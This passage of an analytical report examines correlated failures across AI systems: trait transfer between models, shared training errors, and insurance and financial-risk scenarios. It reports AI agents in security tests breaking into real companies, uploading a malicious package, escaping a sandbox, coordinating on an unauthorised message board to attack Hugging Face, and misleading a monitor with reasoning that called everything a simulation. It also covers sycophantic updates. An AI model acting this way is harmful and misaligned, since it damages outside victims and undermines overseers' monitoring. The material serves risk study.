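Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights (parameters), and they explained this with a mathematical argument.

Let Δ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its preference. This change shifts the teacher's outputs on the number task by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

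Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the same general direction as the teacher's, and its taste in animals may change along with them. The argument doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. It also doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because the same change in its outputs may require a quite different change in its weights.

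*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. It identified a direction inside each model associated with a trait. Pushing a model in that direction improved its predictions of text from a biased copy of itself more reliably than of text from a different biased model.

Tang and colleagues trained many students to test which shared features matter. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students.

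| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
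| OLMo: neither starting weights nor training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was much stronger within one model, but some also occurred between models with different designs. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at modelling language. Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, and the traits were harmless preferences.

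Developers also often train small models on a larger model's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the text. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text did not mention bears, but the student still received the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded those names in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply.

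### How fragile the effect is

In the replication, a Mistral model showed almost no subliminal learning, and some Qwen student models became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is typically absent then. However, Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they adjusted all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which uses a stronger way of biasing the teacher, also reports that low-rank adaptation isn't necessary.

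A student that has acquired a trait may not always show it. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of replies when given the same general instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Two products built on the same defective model could therefore behave quite differently if their developers wrote different instructions. The beta-factor model, in which a shared cause always disables every unit, would overstate how often such products fail together.

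### One training error in several released models

The experiments show that defects can spread through training data and weights, but they can't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted the defects. AI companies have reported a few real cases.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless defect. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in them as in other replies.

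The habit also spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI uses text from its models in later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The new model mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered the personality with it. OpenAI could trace this habit by searching for a few odd words, but a slight tendency to recommend excessive drug doses would be much harder to find.

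Anthropic describes a potentially more serious error in its report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. The model works through problems in a written chain of thought before answering. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour and try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because that could teach it to hide its reasoning. A technical error gave the software that scored Mythos Preview's work access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes of one kind. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

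OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the effects were probably small. But it warns that later models may inherit flaws from earlier models whose outputs they learn from, making those flaws harder to fix. The two companies could have made this mistake without sharing any software.

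These reports don't provide a base rate for training errors because they don't give the number of training runs without such errors and can't include errors that nobody has found.

### Counting products and counting models

When products can inherit a defect from a shared component, a long list of trouble-free products is weaker evidence that the defect is rare. Suppose 60 companies each sell a product based on a language model, and none of the products has a certain defect. If these were 60 independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5% on the probability of the defect. But if the products use only three base models and the defect would come from the base model, there are only three trials, and solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 63%. If the defect would come from a dataset used to train all three models, there is one trial and the bound is 95%.

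The products may also be unevenly spread. If 40 use one base model, 15 use another and 5 use the third, and products with the same base model always share the defect or its absence, the effective sample size for the average product is

1 / [(40/60)² + (15/60)² + (5/60)²] ≈ 1.9.

Additional products still help to find defects because they bring different users and instructions. If each of 20 products built on the same base model independently has a 5% chance of revealing a defect in it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The additional products make it easier to learn whether that model is sound, but they provide little evidence about how often new base models are defective.

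It can be hard to tell how many models are independent. Tang and colleagues discovered that some of the Pythia models they planned to use had the same random starting weights, though these were supposed to differ. The team had to train two new models before they could test whether the starting weights mattered.

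## Case reports of coincident failures in AI services and testing

Outsiders often learn only when a component fails that several AI services depend on it. A case report, a detailed account of one failure, can show what the services shared and how the fault reached each one. Cases from 2025 and 2026 involve a testing contractor, a model update, a network company, a software package and a large group of agents.

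### One contractor for four companies

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack computers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used Irregular, an Israeli security company, for some of these tests. In a typical test, the model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The companies turn off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the model can do, so connecting the test network to the internet is dangerous.

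Some of Irregular's networks had such a connection, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that followed. In the first, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and broke into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

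These incidents happened during tests rather than public use, but the victims had not agreed to take part. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

Anthropic had noticed nothing either. It began searching its old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and found the three incidents within a day. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website in the same way. Meta confirmed a breach in early August. Google did not confirm until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

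Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first known break-in therefore happened about six months before anyone discovered the problem. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure, and called the repair straightforward.

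### One issue or many incidents

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the companies' disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they all stem from one underlying issue. It traces that issue to a single test, whose invented company name matched a real domain. This doesn't fit very well with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different test scenarios and only one involved a matching name. The open internet connection is a better candidate for a shared cause.

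Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The right count depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of total harm should include every organisation that a model broke into, but an estimate of how often testing contractors leave their networks open should count Irregular's mistake once, even though it affected four AI companies.

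Outsiders can't work out the total harm from the published reports. Irregular doesn't give the number of incidents, and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Adding up the AI companies' own figures could count some victims twice because, according to Irregular, several clients' models targeted the same domain.

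The shared contractor also makes the four break-ins much weaker evidence that each AI company's risk was high. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of a break-in during its tests. If the break-ins were independent, the probability of all four companies having one in the same year would be one in 160,000, so four break-ins would suggest that the true risk was much higher than 5%. But if one contractor's mistake exposes all four companies, that probability can be close to 5%.

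### Why four in 100,000 predicts little

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. The six runs were not independent, because four of them used the same model in the same scenario and attacked the same company. Ignoring this dependence gives a 95% Poisson interval of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. Adding the fourth incident doesn't give a better rate, because Anthropic hasn't published the number of runs that its first search missed.

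A more serious problem is that the average combines runs with and without the fault. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. If 3,000 did, for example, the rate would be 200 per 100,000 in those runs and zero in the rest.

| Next 100,000 test runs | Expected runs with a break-in |
|---|---|
| Same share of open connections as before | 4 |
| Open connection in every run | 200 |
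| Irregular's fault repaired and no similar fault elsewhere | 0 |

The average is a good forecast only if the mix of runs with and without the fault stays the same. It was far too low for the runs that had the fault, and it is too high now that Irregular has repaired the fault. Irregular's own figure, fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, has the same weakness.

The rate also depends on which model uses the open connection. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the test in which the only way to succeed was to go outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5 rate is about 19,000 times the apparent rate of break-ins in the original records. Anthropic warns that the simulation probably exaggerates the rates, because an automated auditor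 was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The definition of harm was also broader than unauthorised access. Still, changing the model could clearly make the same network fault much more or less harmful.

Repairing Irregular's networks does not remove the risk of failures at other testers. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during a test that began on 25 July, and found 19 cases in which the models went beyond what it had allowed. OpenAI reports that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The institute's security monitoring detected the activity after three days, and staff contained it within about an hour.

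### How the model and its monitor failed together

The open connection allowed the models to attack real systems, but it did not make them do so. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

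The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen during the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The researchers also restarted the original run at various points and added clues that the internet was real. This made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

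The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's safeguards. When researchers used another Claude model to monitor the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the written explanation that everything was a simulation. When they removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Estimating the combined safety of the model and the monitor by multiplying their separate failure rates would have missed this dependence.

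### One update for every user

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. OpenAI was also concerned that the model could fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release was complete by 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but there is no reliable count of how many people the flattery harmed.

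OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its automated tests looked good but did not specifically track flattery, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI's experts also talk to each new model before its release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Willison quotes this description as evidence of how informal AI testing is. Some of the experts thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. The company later called that the wrong decision.

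A larger user test would probably not have helped. If people prefer flattering replies, a test of which replies they prefer will favour the flattering model however many people take part.

The earlier updates gave little warning of the faulty one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If those five include the faulty update, the failure rate was one in five, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%.

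Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic could thus make related mistakes without sharing a model, because both wanted a product that people liked using.

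### A network outage and a malicious package

On 18 November 2025, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at about the same time. Both services relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for websites and filters out attacks. According to Cloudflare's postmortem, a change in database permissions created duplicate entries in a file that the company's machines use to recognise bots. The file grew past its size limit and caused the traffic-handling software to fail. Cloudflare automatically sends new versions of this file to its whole network, so the fault spread around the world within minutes, much as a faulty CrowdStrike update had spread to Windows computers in 2024.

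Traffic through Cloudflare's network began to fail at 11:20 UTC and was mostly back to normal by 14:30, although some systems took until 17:06 to recover. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019, so customers had gone several years without a comparable failure and had little warning of this one.

The Cloudflare outage disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours, so the models' different errors didn't help anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT. If each service were unavailable for three hours a year at independent random times, both would be unavailable together for about four seconds a year on average.

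The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM was less visible. LiteLLM is a software package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. A business may install it to avoid depending on a single model, but LiteLLM then becomes a shared component. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. These versions collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. In a security notice, LiteLLM's maintainers linked the attack to Trivy, a previously compromised security scanner that they used when building the package.

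PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. The discovery was partly luck, because one developer investigated after a bug in the malicious code made his computer run out of memory. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The Cloudflare outage affected many customers whatever they did that day, whereas the malicious versions of LiteLLM affected only computers that installed them before PyPI intervened. LiteLLM's maintainers reported that users of their official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, were safe because the versions of the packages it depended on were set in advance. A business that relied heavily on LiteLLM could therefore escape harm by not updating that day.

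The damage can also last much longer than the fault. A chatbot works again once the network recovers, but a thief can use a stolen key until its owner replaces it. The number of downloads is a poor measure of this harm, since some come from automated scanners and others may have exposed keys to hundreds of systems.

### Agents that exchanged messages

Copies of one model can also fail together because they influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in an August 2026 investigation that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

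The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, and that the attack involved four accounts on four outside services. Unlike the models in the Irregular tests, these agents escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

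This was partly a common-cause failure, because the agents faced the same kind of test and may have had the same weaknesses from training. It was also partly a cascade, because a message from one agent could show others what to do or persuade them to help. In the Irregular tests, by contrast, each copy of Claude worked alone, so one copy's break-in did not cause the next.

A simple model of an epidemic shows how much the messages could matter. Suppose a few agents start an attack, any agent can influence any other, and each attacker would recruit R others on average if nobody else had joined yet. If the attack takes off, the share of agents that eventually join, z, satisfies

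z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

With 700 of 1,200 agents, z is 0.58 and R is about 1.5. If OpenAI had blocked half the recruitment, R would have fallen to 0.75, and each initial attacker would have led to an expected total of four attackers, including itself.

The same 58% could arise without recruitment if each agent independently had a 58% chance of attacking. Blocking the messages would then have made no difference. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by running the same test with and without the message board and comparing the number of attackers.

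An experiment by Anthropic suggests that messages from other agents are not always enough to make a model attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack in which a model could find notes from other agents explaining what to do. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38% of runs. If OpenAI's agents had a similar tendency, the message board could have spread a method that many of them were already willing to use. To detect the effects of both the board and the training, a test would have needed a group of agents with that training sharing the board.

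### How far to trust case reports

Case reports are useful for finding dependencies that nobody has listed. A company that reads them might check whether its testing contractor also works for its competitors, or whether its backup model relies on the same network provider as its main model. However, case reports are a biased sample of failures, because some faults are much easier to notice than others.

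| Case | Time from first known harm until the fault or attack ended | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outage | About 3 hours for most traffic | Websites stopped working |
| LiteLLM compromise | Hours | The malicious code crashed a computer |
| Hugging Face attack | About 3 days | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| GPT-4o update | About 4 days | The flattery was obvious in use |
| Irregular's open connection | About 6 months | Anthropic searched old records |

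The failures with obvious symptoms ended within days. Irregular's fault lasted much longer and might have remained unknown if the attack on Hugging Face hadn't prompted Anthropic to look.

Counting incidents by publication date can also mislead. The break-ins during Irregular's tests go back to January, but the companies announced them between July and September. A monthly count would show a sudden rise in incidents that summer, although part of the rise came from one company's search and the disclosures that followed.

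Most of the facts come from the companies responsible, which know the most about what happened but also have reasons to present it favourably. Even an honest first report may be wrong. In July, Anthropic cited as a hopeful sign that the unreleased model had stopped its attack. Researchers later reran the model many times from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. The original outcome was probably lucky, which nobody could have known from that one transcript.

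Outside investigators can reduce this problem. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and has agreed to examine Anthropic's incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also promised four evaluators deep access to its models and systems. It also covers a lawsuit in which California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. Even if that number is right, calculating a failure rate would require a record of how many tests and other tasks OpenAI's agents carried out.

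Better records could supply part of the missing exposure data. The commentary in SC Media recommends that testing contractors keep a dated record of the software version and network settings for every run. Irregular could then count the runs that had an open connection and calculate how often models misused it. Estimating how often contractors leave a connection open would also require records from contractors that have had no incidents, which have little reason to publish anything.

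## Loss scenarios used by insurers and financial authorities

Insurers have to decide which risks to cover next year before better records are available. For ordinary claims, such as those arising when a shop's chatbot promises a refund the shop doesn't offer, they multiply the frequency of claims by the average cost and add a margin. Accumulation, where one event hits many insured parties, often has no known frequency, so insurers describe an event, suppose that it happens and add up the claims. Financial authorities use similar scenarios to examine whether one failure could disrupt many banks.

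### Why a one-in-200-year total can miss the worst event

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The average total is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, and the normal approximation gives a one-in-200-year total of

100 + 2.58 × 9.95 ≈ $126 million.

Claims have a 0.5% chance of exceeding this total in any given year. European and British rules set insurers' capital requirements by the same standard.

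Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's risk comes from one event that strikes all 10,000 firms, with a probability of 0.1% per year. The average total is still $100 million, including $10 million from the shared event. But the one-in-200-year total falls to about $115 million, because there are fewer ordinary losses and the shared event is too rare to affect the figure. If the shared event happens, it costs $10 billion, equal to 100 years of average claims.

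Losses exceed the one-in-200-year total in 0.5% of years, but that total does not measure how large those losses can be. In this portfolio, the one-in-900-year total is below $130 million, while the one-in-1,100-year total is $10 billion.

| Source of the losses | Average year | One-in-200-year total | Average of the worst 0.5% of years | Cost of one shared event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | $100 million | $126 million | $129 million | None |
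| A tenth from one supplier that all firms use | $100 million | $115 million | $2.1 billion | $10 billion |
| A tenth from ten suppliers with 1,000 firms each | $100 million | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion |

In the last row, each supplier independently has a 0.1% chance of failing per year. The largest single event is a tenth as large as with one supplier, but some supplier fails about once a century, which is often enough to raise the one-in-200-year total. An insurer that looked only at that total would prefer the single-supplier portfolio, even though it could lose $10 billion on it.

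Averaging over the worst years gives a more sensible ranking, and Swiss insurance rules use such an average. But the average only helps if someone has included the shared event in the model and given it a probability. Twenty years of claims would probably contain no shared event and average about $90 million a year, so the insurer might conclude that it was charging too much.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

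The best-known real event of this kind, which didn't involve AI, happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million (Willard, 2024, *CrowdStrike outage insured losses to range from $540m to $1.08bn, says Parametrix*).

The most widely quoted loss estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. Its *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted 124 of the 499 Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft and caused them $5.4 billion in direct losses. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the average loss between $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines. The Society of Actuaries'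 *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that healthcare companies had the largest total loss, at $1.94 billion.

Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of Fortune 500 firms' estimated $5.4 billion in losses from the CrowdStrike outage, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. Large companies bear the first part of a loss themselves, and their policies often have low limits compared with what an outage can cost. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, two other firms that analyse insurance risk, also concluded that most of the damage was uninsured, according to Gorelick (2024). The insurer Beazley didn't change its profitability guidance, and the ratings agency Fitch expected the industry to avoid a major financial impact (Cohn, 2024, *Fortune 500 Firms To See $5.4 Billion In CrowdStrike Losses*).

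These figures are rough. Parametrix published its estimate five days after the outage, using its own loss model and an insured share from past studies rather than actual claims. The estimate left out smaller companies, firms outside the United States and knock-on losses. Estimates for a later outage are no more precise. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* estimates that a November 2025 failure at a major technology provider cost between $5 billion and $15 billion.

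The CrowdStrike outage still helps correct the invented portfolio's assumption that the shared event hits every firm equally hard. If the event hit only a quarter of them, as the outage did, the loss would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still 25 years of average claims.

The pattern of losses depends on which component fails, so a failure at an AI supplier would have its own. Parametrix warns insurers not to use the CrowdStrike outage as their main data point for cloud failures, because hospitals were heavily exposed to CrowdStrike but are less exposed to the large cloud providers. The reverse is true of software companies. Of the 6,000 that Parametrix monitors, about 300 report an interruption on a normal working day and 700 did during the CrowdStrike outage, but some earlier outages affected more than 1,000.

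Most of the damage also ended when engineers got the computers working again. The Actuarial Review mentions an argument by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer that cyber events are reversible, which limits how large the losses can become. That seems reasonable for an outage, but less reassuring for a model that gives wrong drug doses, because restoring the old version doesn't undo the injuries.

### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

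Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses that the insurer never priced. Insurers call this silent cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an account from the insurance agents' association Big “I”.

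The three exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover claims by other people against a business. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The wording in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) is broad. It excludes any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, whether the cause is one wrong answer or a fault in a model with millions of users.

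In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. The exclusion applies to the use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording. She expects insurers to adopt it quickly, but thinks some will hold back to avoid losing customers. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse some customers altogether.

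Fear of accumulation is probably only one reason for the exclusions. The same article cites a study that found AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, and most of these seem to be separate disputes over issues like copyright and privacy.

The ISO exclusions may also do little to limit insurers' losses from the most obvious accumulation event, a widely used model that stops working. Most customers would lose business rather than injure anyone, and would claim on cyber policies, which these exclusions don't change. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruption involving AI.

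Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo sell separate AI policies, according to the Royal Gazette's summary of a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. AXA XL, Hiscox and Beazley have instead clarified what their existing products cover. Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated parties, and Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, adds that existing methods struggle to model such losses. In a statement from Lockton, an executive at Armilla says that AI will cause systemic events and that only the timing is uncertain. Armilla has a commercial interest in that view, but it would also have to pay some of the claims. A specialist AI insurer may be especially exposed, because its customers all use AI and many probably depend on the same few models.

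The most detailed published list of scenarios is in CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk*. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI losses into six categories: legal exposure from a model's design, bad output, bad automated decisions, physical harm, malicious use, and failures in the AI supply chain. They expect the last category to include the events that affect the most organisations at once, such as a poisoned model or a flaw in a common plug-in.

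A supplier can also become unavailable without any technical fault. Laux and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Fable 5 model was on sale for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal, which cut off every customer. The model returned on 1 July. They don't give a probability or a loss for any of the six families, so an insurer could use the list to check its policies but not to set a price.

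### What financial authorities have observed

Financial authorities also worry about shared suppliers, but they have observed much less than their scenarios describe. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board, which coordinates national regulators, finds that a few companies dominate the markets for AI chips and cloud services. So far, banks seem to make little use of generative AI in critical functions.

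| Subject | Observed | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few companies dominate chips and cloud services | One supplier's outage stops critical services at many banks |
| Lending and trading | Few authorities collect data on correlated behaviour | Many lenders misprice credit in the same way, or many traders sell at once |
| Software flaws | AI is finding flaws much faster than before | Attackers use one flaw against many banks, or rushed repairs cause outages |

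The second row comes partly from the Bank of England, which warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in models could lead many firms to misjudge credit risk. AI trading strategies could also become more correlated. Both scenarios are plausible but hypothetical.

Concentration also affects outages and defects differently. The Financial Stability Board notes that banks can store open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on their own computers. If a hundred banks did this with the same model, they would no longer depend on one company's servers, but they would all share any defect in the model. Banks using different models would avoid the shared defect but could still have outages at the same time, as when Cloudflare's failure disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

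The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) presents three indicative scenarios, not forecasts, for how advanced AI could affect the cyber security of the financial system. In the best case, companies repair software flaws as fast as attackers find them, although the constant repairs strain their staff. In the middle case, the largest firms cope, but failures at shared suppliers, software components or telecoms companies disrupt several institutions at once. The Bank notes that an International Monetary Fund (IMF) analysis also emphasised this danger. In the worst case, known but unrepaired flaws accumulate and attackers exploit the same ones at many firms.

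Good evidence shows that flaws are being discovered faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The Bank expects more frequent and more urgent repairs in all three scenarios, which would increase the number of errors. CrowdStrike's faulty update was itself meant to protect customers. If one update in 1,000 is badly faulty, a supplier that goes from 50 updates a year to 200 will release a bad one every five years on average instead of every 20, even if haste doesn't make the updates worse.

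Banks have little say over the changes suppliers make to their products. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, an advisory group, discussed how suppliers often update products at short notice, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). British authorities can designate key suppliers for direct supervision, but the chair of a parliamentary committee complained in April that these powers were unused, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The government expected to make its first designation decisions before the end of the year.

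### Turning expert opinion into a probability

When there are too few events to count, analysts can ask experts. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, did this in mid-2025. It offered its members 65 AI loss scenarios and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios received enough responses to report, with 6 to 19 each. The association rated viability and magnitude out of five, then multiplied the two ratings.

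| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives clients wrong professional advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction causes system downtime | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Faulty AI-designed product needs a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

These scores are not expected losses, because the viability score is based partly on how widely businesses use AI, and an event scoring four need not be twice as likely as one scoring two. The association says the ratings reflect opinions, not claims data. Many respondents found the questions hard because they didn't know how their customers used AI.

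The survey also left out accumulation, because the magnitude score measures the loss on one policy. If each policy has a $1 million limit, bad advice that uses up one policy's limit costs the insurer $1 million. Downtime that uses 15% of each limit would cost $1.5 billion if it struck 10,000 policyholders at once, but it would get a lower magnitude score.

A more ambitious model breaks the event into causal steps, each with an estimated probability. In a structured elicitation, experts usually give low, central and high estimates in private, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Organisers may also include questions with known answers and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

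Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that a supplier produces a badly faulty update in a given year, a 20% chance that its tests miss the fault and a 10% chance that the update reaches nearly every customer before anyone stops it. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, the probability of the shared event in the invented portfolio.

The steps make the reasoning easier to check, but their errors multiply. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could range from 0.004% to 2.7%. The average yearly cost of the shared event would then be between about $400,000 and $270 million, compared with $90 million for all the ordinary losses.

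Multiplying the three averages also assumes that the steps are independent. A supplier in a hurry may write worse updates, test them less and release them faster. Suppose this happens one year in five, and the three probabilities in those years are 17%, 52% and 30%. In other years they are 2%, 12% and 5%. The averages are still 5%, 20% and 10%, but the probability of all three steps rises from 0.1% to 0.54%. That is just above the one-in-200 threshold of 0.5%, so the insurer's one-in-200-year total rises from about $115 million to $10 billion.

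How analysts combine two expert estimates can change the result about fivefold. If one expert estimates a probability of 0.01% and another 1%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%, but the geometric mean, which averages the exponents when the estimates are written as powers of ten, is 0.1%.

No supplier's history is long enough to test a forecast of 0.1% per year, but analysts can test some of its steps. A supplier's log may contain hundreds of updates, which is enough to estimate how often they are faulty and how quickly they spread. The step that stops a global failure is harder to test because it has rarely been needed.

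### Why earthquakes are easier to model

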